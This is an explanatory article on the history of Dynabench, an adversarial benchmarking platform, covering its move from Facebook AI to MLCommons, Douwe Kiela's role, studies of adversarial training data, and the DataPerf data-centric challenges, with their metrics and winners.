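# Dynabench after Facebook AI: Douwe Kiela, MLCommons and data-centric benchmarks

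## How Dynabench worked at Facebook AI

Dynabench is an open-source web platform on which people write examples to try to make a live AI model answer wrongly. The examples that succeed are used to measure the model and train a stronger one. Facebook AI, the company's research arm, launched the platform in September 2020 with four tasks in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Dynabench* by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) laid out the design. Its lead author, Douwe Kiela, was then a researcher at Facebook AI. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, took over the platform in 2022. By that year, Kiela had moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

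Kiela objected to static benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which researchers score every model. These benchmarks saturate, meaning that models soon score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) puts the time models needed to reach human level at about 18 years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about one year for GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Yet models that beat the human score still failed on simple examples from outside the test. This was partly because of annotator artifacts, accidental patterns left in a dataset by the people who write it. In tests that ask questions about pictures, for instance, the answer to "how many" is so often "2" that a model can score points without using the picture. Trust was also a problem, since researchers usually reported their own models' scores. Kiela (2022), in *Rethinking Benchmarking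 in AI*, a set of talk slides, warned that small differences in evaluation code can produce very different results.

### The collection loop

Each task on Dynabench has a task owner, the research group that sets it up and runs it. The owner decides the format of the inputs and outputs, uploads passages for people to write about, and chooses one or more strong models as the target. Groups at the University of North Carolina, University College London and Stanford owned three of the first four tasks. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Sheffield owned the fourth, on hate speech.

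A writer then opens the task in a browser. Most writers were crowdworkers, though the hate speech group hired and trained its own analysts. In natural language inference, where the model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, the writer sees a passage and a target label. The writer tries to write a statement that fits the label but that the model will misjudge. The model's answer and probabilities appear almost at once, and the writer can inspect which words most influenced the answer. The writer can try something else if the model was right, or add a note on why it was wrong.

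Other people then check the example, because a writer can also "fool" a model by being mistaken about the right answer, and such an example isn't evidence of a weakness in the model. Once the owner has enough confirmed examples, the round closes. The owner trains a better model on the data collected so far and starts a new round with it.

Facebook researchers had already tried this on a smaller scale. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) ran three rounds of natural language inference, first against a single model and then against groups of stronger models trained on the earlier rounds. Models that scored above 90% on the older static sets scored no higher than 50% on its second and third rounds.

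The platform's own measure is the validated model error rate, or vMER:

vMER = model errors that other people confirm ÷ all examples submitted

Suppose writers submit 20 restaurant reviews and the model disagrees with the writer's label on five. Validators agree with the writer on three of those and find the other two mislabelled. The two mislabelled reviews stay in the denominator but don't count as model errors, so the vMER is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Counting all five disagreements would give 25%.

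Kiela and colleagues reported rates from 33% for natural language inference to 44% for hate speech, and concluded that language processing was far from solved. They also warned against comparing tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed. The rate depends on how hard people try and what help they have, as well as on the model.

Kiela's slides illustrate this with question answering. Standard collection, with no model to beat, gave a vMER of 0.63% at 56.3 seconds per example. Adversarial collection with generative assistants gave 6.08% at 43.8 seconds. An assistant is a second model that suggests a question, and in this version an answer too, which the writer can accept, edit or discard. *Models in the Loop* (2021) describes the experiment, in which Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues collected 2,000 validated examples in each of twenty settings. Its main results differ slightly from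 the slides: 0.63% at a median of 57.2 seconds for standard collection, 1.86% at 61.5 seconds for adversarial collection without assistants, and between 2.90% and 9.53% with both kinds of suggestion. The slides' 6.08% is within that range, but none of the settings exactly matches the slides' figures for assisted collection.

Bartolo and colleagues estimated that one confirmed model-fooling question took more than three hours of standard writing, about 81 minutes of unaided adversarial writing, and 11 minutes in the best assisted setting. Writers in all of these settings fooled the model at rates far below the 34% that the main Dynabench paper gave for question answering. By then the target model was harder to fool and validation was stricter. Writers could also submit questions that the model got right, which the first round of question answering had not allowed.

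### Dynaboard and Dynatask

Two practical problems kept outsiders away from Dynabench. Its benchmarks changed every round, so old scores couldn't be compared with new ones, and adding a task took months of coding with the Dynabench team.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let the platform test old models on new rounds of data. Researchers uploaded the model itself instead of reporting their own scores, and the platform ran it on every test set under the same hardware limits, an approach the paper called evaluation as a service. Uploading a standard sentiment model took roughly ten lines of code.

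The leaderboard combined five metrics: performance (usually accuracy or something close to it), speed, memory, fairness and robustness. Since nobody can add gigabytes to percentage points, Dynaboard first estimated an exchange rate. It ranked the models by performance, divided the gap in, say, memory between each neighbouring pair by their gap in performance, and averaged the results without regard to sign. If half a gigabyte of saved memory trades for one point of accuracy, a whole gigabyte counts as two points. The final score, the Dynascore, is a weighted sum:

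Dynascore = sum over all metrics of (weight × metric value ÷ exchange rate)

By default, performance carries half the weight and the other four metrics carry an eighth each. At the exchange rate above, a model with 80% accuracy that saves 10 gigabytes of memory would earn 40 points for accuracy and 2.5 for memory. Users can change the weights to see how the ranking changes. On the sentiment task, FastText replaced the large model T5 in third place when speed and memory were given more weight. FastText is much lighter than T5 and was about 20 points less accurate.

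The fairness metric was the weakest part. It swapped pronouns, or replaced a name such as "James" with "Jamal", and checked whether the model's answer changed. A program that always gives the most common label therefore scores a perfect 100. Ma and colleagues knew the measure was crude but preferred it to having none.

Dynatask let owners set up in minutes the kind of project that had taken months of coding. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala et al., 2022) describes a short configuration file in which the owner specifies the input (two pieces of text, for example), the output (a label) and the metrics. The software uses that file to generate the pages for writing and validating examples, the leaderboard, and the hosting for uploaded models. Owners still needed an administrator's approval, and they had to find and pay their own crowdworkers. They could also accept training data instead of models,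 an option that the DataPerf benchmarks used for image labelling.

Facebook AI (2021) opened Dynatask to all researchers on Dynabench's first anniversary. It counted 400,000 raw examples, eight published papers and four large open datasets for the year. The platform had also hosted a machine translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs. Its organisers used the model uploads and scoring but collected no data on the platform, so some people already wanted the software without the adversarial method.

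### Whether the loop makes better models

The loop clearly worked for finding a model's mistakes, but Kiela and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they did not know whether the resulting examples make good training data. The studies that followed used language models from 2018 to 2020, such as BERT and RoBERTa, so their results may not apply to newer models.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran the cleanest test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions to fool the model BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or with no model involved. Everyone worked from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, with a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled a model. The project cost about $50,000 and took seven months. The researchers then trained models on equal amounts of each kind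 of data.

Training on adversarial data usually improved results on other adversarial tests, but usually hurt them on 12 question-answering datasets from outside the study. BERT did significantly better with the standard data on nine of the 12, and on six of those the gap exceeded ten points. One exception was DROP, another adversarially collected dataset, where adversarial training often helped. The questions suggest that writers who got instant feedback learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. In one sample of questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the matching standard sample. This may explain the weaker results, since a model trained on such questions learns from a skewed sample of what people ask.

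The Dynabench team had anticipated some of this. Kiela and colleagues called unnatural data "a real risk" and recommended mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones for both training and testing. The randomised study partly supports that advice. When Kaushik and colleagues added each new dataset to the original training data, adversarial data matched standard data on more of the outside tests, though standard data still did better on many of them.

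In the assistant experiment, however, Bartolo and colleagues found that unaided adversarial data scored higher than standard data on the same family of outside datasets, by 58.8 points to 52.0. They used only 2,000 training examples per setting, against more than 11,000 in the randomised study, and a much stronger model in the loop. Either difference might explain the reversal, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

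A second reply was that one round is too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), again including Kiela, ran 20 rounds of natural language inference. To make that affordable, they used only ten paragraphs of text. One group of workers wrote without a model, another wrote against a model that never changed, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group produced 550 statements per round. For the test set, researchers wrote about 1,000 statements on the same paragraphs without a model in the loop.

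The model trained on standard data did best for the first four rounds, but then its performance levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors and reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial statements were also more varied and had fewer artifacts. A model that saw only the statement, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly 70% of the time, down from 75% with standard data.

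This is good evidence that the loop covers a narrow subject more thoroughly. It is a weaker answer to the randomised study, because the test covered only the ten training paragraphs. On two outside test sets, Wallace and colleagues found no real difference between the groups. Kiela nonetheless drew a broad lesson in the slides, asking why anyone would still collect data the static way.

Adversarial examples were about twice as expensive in the 20-round study. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an *Adversarial NLI* example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for its static predecessors, but argued that a dynamic dataset might be better value because it could last longer as a benchmark.

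The launch post had made a bolder promise, that the process "cannot saturate". In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) examined mathematically whether models trained in such a loop keep improving. Suppose the starting data resemble the real target, model builders can always reduce the error rate to a small level ε on any data they receive, and annotators can find every kind of mistake the current model makes. Each round adds those mistakes to the data, and at the end all the models vote on each answer. After three rounds, the error of the vote falls to the order of ε². If ε is 10%, that is roughly 1%, ignoring constant factors.

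After that, progress can stop because training is imperfect and a later model can lose what an earlier one had learned. With perfect training, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so any two of the three could outvote the third. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds there are cases in which the error never drops below ε²/8. Wrong labels add to the problem, because no model can get them right consistently and the loop keeps collecting them as "mistakes".

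The Dynabench team had themselves warned about forgetting. They proposed testing on all earlier rounds and expected annotators to remove any remaining bias in the long run. The theorem undercuts that expectation because its loop keeps the data from every round and can still stall. Since this is a worst-case result, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on an image dataset and a language dataset to see how often the bad case arises. The error levelled off above zero in both. The simulations reweighted existing examples rather than having people write new ones.

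The 20-round study may be consistent with the theory, even though its adversarial data kept helping well past round three. Its 550 statements are far from all of a model's mistakes, so many rounds in the study may equal one round in the theory. Shirali and colleagues also found a design with a lower floor, of the order of ε³. It runs the three-round loop three times, each time starting from the mistakes that the previous group of models made by majority vote, and needs nine rounds of annotation instead of the simple version's three.

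## The transfer to MLCommons and Kiela's part in it

MLCommons took over Dynabench in 2022, when researchers still disagreed about the value of adversarial training data. MLCommons is best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLPerf began in 2018, and its backers launched MLCommons in December 2020 to work on datasets and shared tools as well. Google (2020), one of those backers, argued that the field needed good metrics to identify the best ideas, and that this would take both academics and industry. *Prosperity of the Commons*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Facebook among the companies with a representative on the founding board.

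When it announced the transfer, MLCommons said it hoped Dynabench would do for machine-learning software what MLPerf had done for hardware. That meant giving the field standard metrics on which companies and researchers would compete. MLPerf's success would be hard to match. insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2022) reported nearly 5,300 performance results from a single round that September. Hardware is also easier to benchmark, since chip makers can time their products on the same fixed workload, whereas Dynabench error rates depend on who writes the test examples.

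MLCommons also had a more immediate use for the platform. It was preparing DataPerf, a competition for datasets and the methods used to build them, and planned to run it on Dynabench.

### What moved, and when

In April 2022, Thrush and colleagues still listed Facebook's GitHub page as the address of the Dynabench code. The old repository of Kiela and colleagues now directs contributors to a new one at MLCommons. The website stayed at dynabench.org, but MLCommons became responsible for hosting its benchmarks. MLCommons engineers also began working on a new release with the existing contributors, hoping to make the platform easier to use and open it to more types of benchmark. An MLCommons working group, which outsiders could apply to join, took over the planning.

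MLCommons most likely announced the transfer in the summer of 2022, and no later than 8 September. The announcement is undated, but MLCommons listed it after a post about an upcoming workshop on 14 July and before the MLPerf results that insideHPC dates to 8 September. The organisers of DataPerf (2022) held a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML on 22 July, and the description on ICML's site still counted Dynabench as separate from MLCommons' own projects.

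MLCommons wrote that Facebook launched Dynabench in 2018, which is almost certainly a mistake. Meta AI dates its launch post to 24 September 2020, and even *Adversarial NLI*, the smaller experiment that came before the platform, is from 2019. MLPerf began in 2018, so MLCommons may have mixed up the two.

The announcement also reported over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples on the platform. Growth in examples seems to have slowed. Facebook already had over 400,000 when it launched Dynaboard in May 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Facebook Launches An Evaluation-As-A-Service Framework For ML Models*. On those figures, people wrote about 400,000 examples in the first eight months and perhaps 100,000 in the next fifteen or so. These numbers are rounded, and Facebook and MLCommons may have counted differently.

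### The first working group

Kiela chaired the first Dynabench working group with Adina Williams, a researcher at Facebook AI with a doctorate in linguistics. MLCommons' *Dynabench Working Group* page presents the platform as a scientific experiment to find out whether the field can progress faster "if data is collected dynamically, with humans and models in the loop". The group promised a development roadmap, the platform itself and support for its users, but not the study comparing dynamic with static collection that was needed to answer that question.

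The page's biography of Kiela still placed him at Facebook, which he had left by January 2022. The biography may have been out of date, but MLCommons and Facebook had been working together for some time. When MLCommons announced DataPerf, with challenges planned for 2022, it was already drawing on the Dynabench team and on researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer, co-wrote the Dynatask paper with Thrush and colleagues, and that year he also gave a talk, *MLCommons and Public Datasets*, as president of MLCommons.

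MLCommons gave no reason for Facebook giving up the platform, and neither Facebook nor Kiela appears to have explained it publicly. In September 2021, Facebook AI was still inviting researchers to request their own tasks and promising that Dynabench would "continue to evolve and change as the community grows". Kiela left around the end of that year. In June 2022, Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) reported that Meta was moving its AI research lab into the research unit of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division.

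Either event could have made Dynabench harder to keep going, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The reorganisation seems the weaker explanation, because the work with MLCommons began before it. A consortium also suited a platform on which university groups owned most of the early tasks.

That summer, researchers also tried to build a community around the method. The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection took place in Seattle on 14 July 2022, alongside NAACL, a conference on language processing. The workshop included a panel and a shared task, a small contest in which several teams work on the same problem. In its post about the workshop, MLCommons praised the method for producing creative and varied data, but repeated the Dynabench team's advice to mix such data with ordinary examples.

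The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, lists nine papers from the *Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) and no later edition. The workshop doesn't seem to have become a series, although researchers may have continued the work elsewhere.

### Kiela after Facebook

Kiela left Facebook before Dynabench moved to MLCommons. According to The Org's profile *Douwe Kiela*, he worked at Facebook from October 2016 to December 2021, at Hugging Face throughout 2022, and at Contextual AI from January 2023. The transfer came in the middle of his year at Hugging Face. He remained publicly involved, and gave a talk called *Dynabench <3 DataPerf* at the DataPerf workshop that July. He also ended his slides on rethinking benchmarks by announcing the work with MLCommons, and credited his collaborators with the projects.

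Kiela made his fullest case for Dynabench from this period in an April 2022 interview with Potts and Yu (2022), *Podcast episode*. Chris Potts, one of the interviewers, had worked on the platform with him. Kiela argued that a model's validated error rate is more informative than its accuracy on "a usually very arbitrary test set", especially for anyone deciding whether to deploy it. He said that banks had used sentiment models trained on film or restaurant reviews, which contained nothing about finance, and that proper adversarial testing would probably have revealed the problem.

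Kiela went further on training, calling the 20-round study "the first proof that this method really works" and saying that, if the result held up, people should stop collecting data the standard way. He acknowledged that it needed more validation, but described adversarial collection as both cheaper and better. That description was too generous, because adversarial examples cost more in the 20-round study and led to weaker results on outside datasets in the randomised one.

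Kiela thought the models had basically solved simple question answering on Wikipedia passages, so writers now needed contrived and rather dull examples to fool them. The platform's model for answering questions about pictures was still much easier to fool. Improvement is awkward for a method that relies on finding mistakes, because researchers may learn less about ordinary use from the mistakes that remain.

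Meanwhile, Kiela was working at Hugging Face to get researchers to compute scores in the same way. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022), on which he was the last author, introduced two tools. One of them, Evaluate, is a library with more than 50 standard implementations of ways to score models, compare their predictions and examine datasets. Each implementation comes with a card explaining how to use it and where it can mislead.

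The paper's example is BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, which changes with the way a user splits text into words. In a survey of 770 translation papers, 99.8% reported it, even though researchers had proposed 108 alternatives over the decade. Von Werra and colleagues sampled ten papers a year from a language-processing conference over two decades. The newer papers used more datasets and metrics, but fewer of them tested whether their results were statistically significant.

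Evaluation on the Hub turned the library into a free service. Hugging Face's *Douwe Kiela* page dates the service's announcement to 28 June 2022, weeks before the likely date of the transfer. A user chose a task, a dataset, some metrics and one or more models on a web page. The service downloaded the data and models, computed the scores, and proposed adding the results to each model's public documentation. A model's owner could decline to display a bad score there, but the proposal stayed public.

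This was essentially the idea behind Dynaboard on a much larger scale, covering more than 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets. Tristan Thrush, who led the Dynatask paper, also worked on it. The big difference was that nobody was writing examples to fool the models. Users could add new datasets, but the service mostly made scores on fixed test sets easier to trust and reproduce, and it did little about saturation, Kiela's original complaint.

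In the slides, Kiela presented the Hugging Face tools and Dynabench as two answers to the same problems. He argued that people really care whether an AI system can deal with them as they expect and in their best interests, and that existing benchmarks did not measure this. Dynabench did have people interact with the model, but they were trying to fool it, unlike typical users.

Kiela then co-founded Contextual AI, which builds AI systems that answer from a company's own documents, and has since moved to Google DeepMind. Some of his published work still concerns evaluation. Hugging Face lists him as an author of *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, an early 2025 paper about using AI models to oversee other models. Dynabench had given that job to people.

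### The merger with DataPerf

By April 2023 the Dynabench working group had a new co-chair, Max Bartolo, according to the slides for MLCommons' *Community Meeting 1Q23* (2023). Bartolo had led the experiment with generative assistants and was working on language models at Cohere, an AI company. It isn't clear when Kiela stepped down.

MLCommons later merged the group with its DataPerf counterpart to form the Data-centric Machine Learning Research working group, or DMLR. "Data-centric" here means trying to improve the data instead of the model. In its announcement of the merger, which is also undated, MLCommons called a DataPerf paper from the NeurIPS 2023 conference "recent", so the merger probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024.

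Bartolo became one of three chairs. The others were Lilith Bat-Leah, who ran data services at Mod Op and had organised much of DataPerf's outreach, and Praveen Paritosh, a Google researcher who worked on data quality. Kiela, the person most closely associated with the platform, had no formal leadership role in it about two years after he left Facebook, though Bartolo provided some continuity with the original team.

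The merger was a natural step because DataPerf already ran its challenges on Dynabench. It also reduced adversarial collection, in which people try to fool a model, to one source of data among several. MLCommons now described the platform as the engine for data-centric benchmarks in general, including tests of data quality and of methods for choosing data.

The new group nevertheless kept the old group's scientific question almost word for word. As of July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still included the question of whether dynamic collection brings faster progress. The group planned to support Dynabench's existing tasks, add three new ones a year, and improve the platform for experiments with large language models. One of the new tasks was to be a major one, with safety as the suggested subject. For DataPerf, the group wanted to run three workshops a year and to measure and improve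 the quality of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

The two projects also shared the goals of finding a "sustainable funding model", working out how to manage Dynabench as a product, and agreeing on how to choose and promote new challenges. MLCommons had taken over a working platform and a large store of data, but apparently no lasting source of funding for research on it. Without that funding, the target of three new tasks a year would have been hard to meet.

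It is uncertain whether the group is still active in 2026, as there is no clear public sign of activity from that year. In July 2025 its page listed two meetings a month, and a copy of MLCommons's GitHub page shows that the Dynabench repository was updated on 25 July. That update is weak evidence of real work, because several other MLCommons projects have the same date.

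## DataPerf: benchmarks that score the data

In most machine-learning contests, everyone receives the same data and competes to build the best model. DataPerf's organisers instead fix the model and its training procedure, and entrants compete by choosing, correcting or buying the data. Any difference between their scores should therefore come from the data.

Mattson and Paritosh (2023) argued in *Data-centric ML benchmarking* that training data limits how good a system can be, while the model only determines how close it gets to that limit. They also criticised drawing the training and test sets from the same pool, which lets a model score well by fitting that pool without solving the real problem.

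### The Roman numeral contest

DataPerf grew out of the Data-Centric AI competition, which Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, launched in June 2021. Entrants received images of Roman numerals and a fixed model for reading them. They could remove bad images, correct labels, add unusual cases or make altered copies, as long as the dataset stayed under a size limit. Ng (2021) counted 2,458 datasets from 489 people and teams in *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!*

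With the original data, the model was 64.4% accurate. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants raised this to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for people. Ng's letter gives slightly higher scores for the top three, between 86.0% and 86.4%. On either figure, better data alone closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the model and people.

Automated ways of selecting and altering images worked best, although the organisers had expected the winners to find and fix wrong labels. Successful entrants also followed much the same routine of picking some images, making altered copies, training the model, and grouping similar mistakes to decide which images to work on next. Mazumder and colleagues took this as a sign that further contests could turn data work into a set of general methods.

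Running the contest was expensive, because the organisers had to train a model for every submission. They used CodaLab, a general contest platform, and concluded that contests for data needed their own tools.

### From the 2022 proposal to the 2023 challenges

Mazumder and colleagues published a much more ambitious proposal in July 2022. It set out a grid, with six kinds of data work on one side and tasks such as image classification and keyword recognition on the other. The six were creating training sets, creating test sets, selecting examples, finding errors, estimating the value of new data, and finding "slices", groups of examples on which a model does badly. For instance, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs may instead detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them, and so miss untreated patients.

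The central idea was a "data ratchet". Some entrants would build training sets for a problem while others built test sets from examples that models got wrong and people got right. Better training data would produce better models, which would call for harder tests, and so on. This is close to Dynabench's original loop, except that separate contests would supply the training and test data. To discourage entrants from submitting the same easy examples, the organisers planned to split the credit for a test example among everyone who submitted it.

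CATS4ML, a contest to find photographs that image models misclassified, was a precedent for the testing half. Entrants produced 15,000 examples, and independent checks confirmed two-thirds of them. By design, the best models scored 0% on the resulting test set, and Mazumder and colleagues hoped this would motivate people to build training data that could raise the score.

The round that opened on 30 March 2023 had five challenges: two on selecting training examples, one on finding wrong labels, one on buying data, and one on finding failures in image generators. None of them paired a training contest with a test contest on the same problem, so the ratchet could not operate. The round also dropped slice discovery and the open-ended creation of training sets. For the valuation task, the proposal had entrants predict how much a new dataset would improve a model, but in 2023 they had to decide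 what to buy. In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2023 paper, Mazumder and colleagues promised "multiple rounds of challenges" and no longer mentioned the ratchet.

### Selecting speech and images

The speech challenge was about keyword spotting, which lets a phone or smart speaker recognise a few words such as its wake phrase. Entrants worked with clips that software had cut from longer recordings, so some clips contained half a word or part of the next one. The challenge used five target words in each of English, Portuguese and Indonesian. The English pool had 3,932 clips of the target words and 10,000 of other words, while the Indonesian pool had 685 and 1,500.

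An entry was a list of clips, capped at either 25 or 60 per language. The server used them to train a small classifier that sorted speech into the five target words or "unknown". It did this ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The score was macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed words and gives each category equal weight.

The July 2023 revision by Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues gives these scores for the baseline, the simple method that the organisers supplied for comparison:

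| Language | Up to 25 clips | Up to 60 clips |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Portuguese | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Indonesian | 0.36 | 0.43 |

In the vision challenge, entrants chose images from a large pool to train three classifiers, one each to recognise cupcakes, hawks and sushi. The images had no reliable labels, but entrants received some correct examples of each concept. The organisers defined the score as mean average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the right images above the wrong ones, but reported the results as F1. Averaged over the three concepts, the organisers' baselines scored 67.7 with a method that groups similar images, 70.8 with a random forest, and 75.5 with a neural network that predicted the missing labels.

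These two challenges used only small classifiers and did not test whether the winning selections would also work well for large neural networks. A good set of 25 clips for a small classifier may not be the best set for a large network.

### Finding the wrong labels

For the debugging challenge, the organisers corrupted some of the labels in a set of correctly labelled images. They flipped some at random and replaced others with machine-generated labels, to imitate the mistakes of automatic labelling. Entrants received the corrupted training set and a separate set with correct labels. Their method had to rank every training image by how urgently its label needed checking.

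The server then worked down the ranking. It corrected the first image if the label was wrong, retrained the classifier, measured its accuracy on a hidden test set, and moved on to the next image. It stopped counting when the classifier reached 95% of the accuracy it would have had with perfectly clean data:

debugging score = images checked before reaching the target ÷ all images in the training set

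A lower score is better. Suppose the training set has 1,000 images and a classifier trained on clean labels is 80% accurate. The target is then 95% of 80%, or 76%. Checking images in random order scored 51.75%, so reaching the target would take about 518 checks. Checking them in their original order scored 53.50%, or 535 checks. DataScope, an existing method that estimates how much each image helps or harms the model, scored 15.54%, or about 155 checks, roughly 360 fewer than random order.

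The score counts every check, including those that find nothing wrong, which makes sense because a person has to look at the image either way. Checks made after the target is reached don't affect it, so a method that finds the most harmful errors quickly but misses the rest can still do well. Entrants submitted working software, which the server ran on several hidden tasks, so the debugging challenge was a better test of a general method than the selection challenges, where entrants submitted only their chosen examples.

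### Buying data

*Data Acquisition* (Chen, Acun and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth challenge in detail. The challenge simulated five markets, each with 20 sellers of data for sentiment analysis, which is judging whether a text is positive or negative. Every seller's full dataset cost $100. The buyer had $150 and could also buy part of a dataset at a proportional price.

Real sellers rarely reveal much before a sale, so entrants saw only five examples from each seller, along with the prices and some summary statistics. These included how strongly each feature of the text correlated with the label. Entrants did get the buyer's own evaluation data. They submitted the amount to buy from each seller, and the server trained a simple classifier on the purchases and scored it:

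acquisition score = 100 × (0.98 × accuracy + 0.02 × share of the budget left unspent)

A buyer who spends $100 and gets 76% accuracy scores 74.5 for accuracy and 0.7 for the unspent third of the budget, for a total of 75.2. Saving money therefore matters very little unless two strategies are almost equally accurate.

The simplest baseline, buying equal amounts from every seller, averaged 75.1 across the five markets. Spending everything on one seller averaged about 71, whether the organisers picked the seller at random or used the same one each time.

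Chen and colleagues found no strategy that won in all five markets. One that matched the sellers' correlations to the buyer's own data came first in three, and other methods won the remaining two. Buying from a single seller could beat all of these strategies if the buyer picked the right seller, but that seller is hard to identify in advance.

### Adversarial Nibbler

The fifth challenge, Adversarial Nibbler, invited people to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Trained raters checked the results, and the organisers planned to release the examples as a public dataset for improving safety.

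### The winners

MLCommons announced winners for the first four challenges but did not say how many people entered. The table compares the winners' scores with the best baseline the organisers reported for each challenge.

| Challenge | Best baseline | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech selection (macro F1) | 42.23 | 46.76 |
| Vision selection (mean F1) | 75.5 | 81.00 |
| Debugging (share checked, lower is better) | 15.54% | 11.58% |
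| Data acquisition | 75.1 | 76.45 |

Paolo Climaco, a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, won the vision challenge by choosing negative examples that were as different as possible from one another. The runners-up scored 78.98 and 78.06, and all three entries beat the strongest baseline. In the debugging challenge, a method from the company Akridata would have needed about 116 checks in the 1,000-image example, 39 fewer than DataScope. Akridata did not release its code.

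The data-acquisition result is less impressive. MLCommons described the winning accuracy as 7.92% better than "the baseline", but it was only about 1.3 points above the strategy of buying equally from every seller, if both figures use the same scale. The top-scoring team, from Columbia University, had also searched for the best single seller by submitting repeatedly to Dynabench. The rules allowed this, though MLCommons acknowledged that it was impractical, since a real buyer cannot try every dataset before paying. Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech shared first place with a slightly lower score of 76.17%, but probably produced the more useful result, using a method that compared the sellers' data with the buyer's.

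Some entrants already had ties to the project. Jonas Mueller, who led the winning speech team from the company Cleanlab, was a co-author of the DataPerf paper, although other people organised the speech challenge. Chen and colleagues name six people who submitted acquisition strategies, including Bilge Acun, who had helped organise the acquisition challenge. The round showed that the format worked, but it is weak evidence of wide outside interest. The Roman numeral contest had drawn hundreds of entrants two years earlier.

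### What Dynabench needed

Facebook had built Dynabench for language tasks, though Dynatask could already accept training data instead of models. Tariq Kane and William Gaviria Rojas of Coactive AI co-wrote the Dynatask paper with Thrush and colleagues, and Gaviria Rojas later helped organise the vision selection challenge.

DataPerf's developers first extended Dynabench to accept lists of training examples, rankings, purchasing plans and complete software packages. They then wrote adaptors, small pieces of code that connect each challenge's own scoring program to the Dynabench leaderboard. A new challenge could therefore use its own metric without a rewrite of the platform.

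The third change was a switch to serverless computing, in which a cloud provider supplies processing power as submissions arrive, so the platform doesn't keep its own machines running. This addressed the cost problem from the Roman numeral contest. Entrants could also run the scoring programs on their own computers for every challenge except Adversarial Nibbler, which relied on commercial image generators.

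Home testing saved money, but it gave speech entrants access to the evaluation data, which they had to promise not to inspect. In 2022, Mazumder and colleagues had proposed a stricter system in which the server would run each entrant's selection method on new words, possibly in another language. As of July 2023, this system, called the "Closed Division", was still only planned.

### Kiela's connection to DataPerf

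Kiela contributed to DataPerf but did not lead it. He was the thirteenth of 47 authors on the NeurIPS paper, whose first two authors, Mark Mazumder and Colby Banbury, were at Harvard. MLCommons does not list him among the creators of the four challenges that had winners. His most direct role was co-chairing the group that ran the host platform.

Kiela had taken part in the wider data-centric movement before then. NeurIPS lists a 2021 workshop talk by him on Facebook's data-centric infrastructure. He also spoke at the DataPerf workshop in July 2022, where Ng gave the keynote on the Roman numeral contest.

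His argument against static benchmarks probably influenced DataPerf more than any of these roles did. Mazumder and colleagues opened their 2022 proposal with the Dynabench team's chart of models overtaking people on one test after another, and Mattson and Paritosh used the chart again when they launched the 2023 round.

### How much of DataPerf was dynamic

In its launch post, MLCommons contrasted ordinary machine learning, which uses static datasets, with DataPerf, which "evolves training and test data alongside models". That description fits the data ratchet better than the challenges that ran. In four of the five, the model and the test were fixed, and only the training data changed between entries. Entrants chose from existing data or decided which labels to check, and nobody wrote new examples to fool a model.

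To tell which of two datasets is better, researchers have to keep the model and the test the same. In an appendix to the later version of the paper, Mazumder and colleagues explain that they tied each challenge to a fixed copy of its code so that it would not change during the competition. They also invited researchers to keep using the 2023 challenges as fixed benchmarks afterwards.

But this leaves DataPerf open to some of Kiela's original objections. Scores on a fixed test can saturate, and entrants can tune their work to it by submitting repeatedly, as the Columbia team did. A hidden set of training data, as planned for the Closed Division, would make such tuning harder but would not stop the test from becoming too easy.

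Chen and colleagues recognised a related limit in the acquisition challenge, which assumed that sellers' datasets never change and that buyers decide only once. In practice, someone training a healthcare assistant might buy some patient records, discover that they include too few elderly people, and go back for more. Chen and colleagues suggested a future benchmark with several rounds of buying.

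Adversarial Nibbler kept much more of the original method. People worked against live models and produced new examples, and MLCommons planned to run it in several rounds. It was the only challenge without a baseline, because its purpose was to collect data.

DataPerf was also supposed to stay dynamic by regularly adding new challenges. When MLCommons announced the winners, it said it would "shortly" give details of a 2024 round, but in 2026 its *DataPerf* repository still listed only the 2023 challenges. Other groups have used the same format without Dynabench. Oumi's *DCVLR Competition Results* describes a contest linked to NeurIPS 2025 in which entrants selected data for models that reason about images, using the organisers' own software.

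## What Dynabench has been used for since, and how widely

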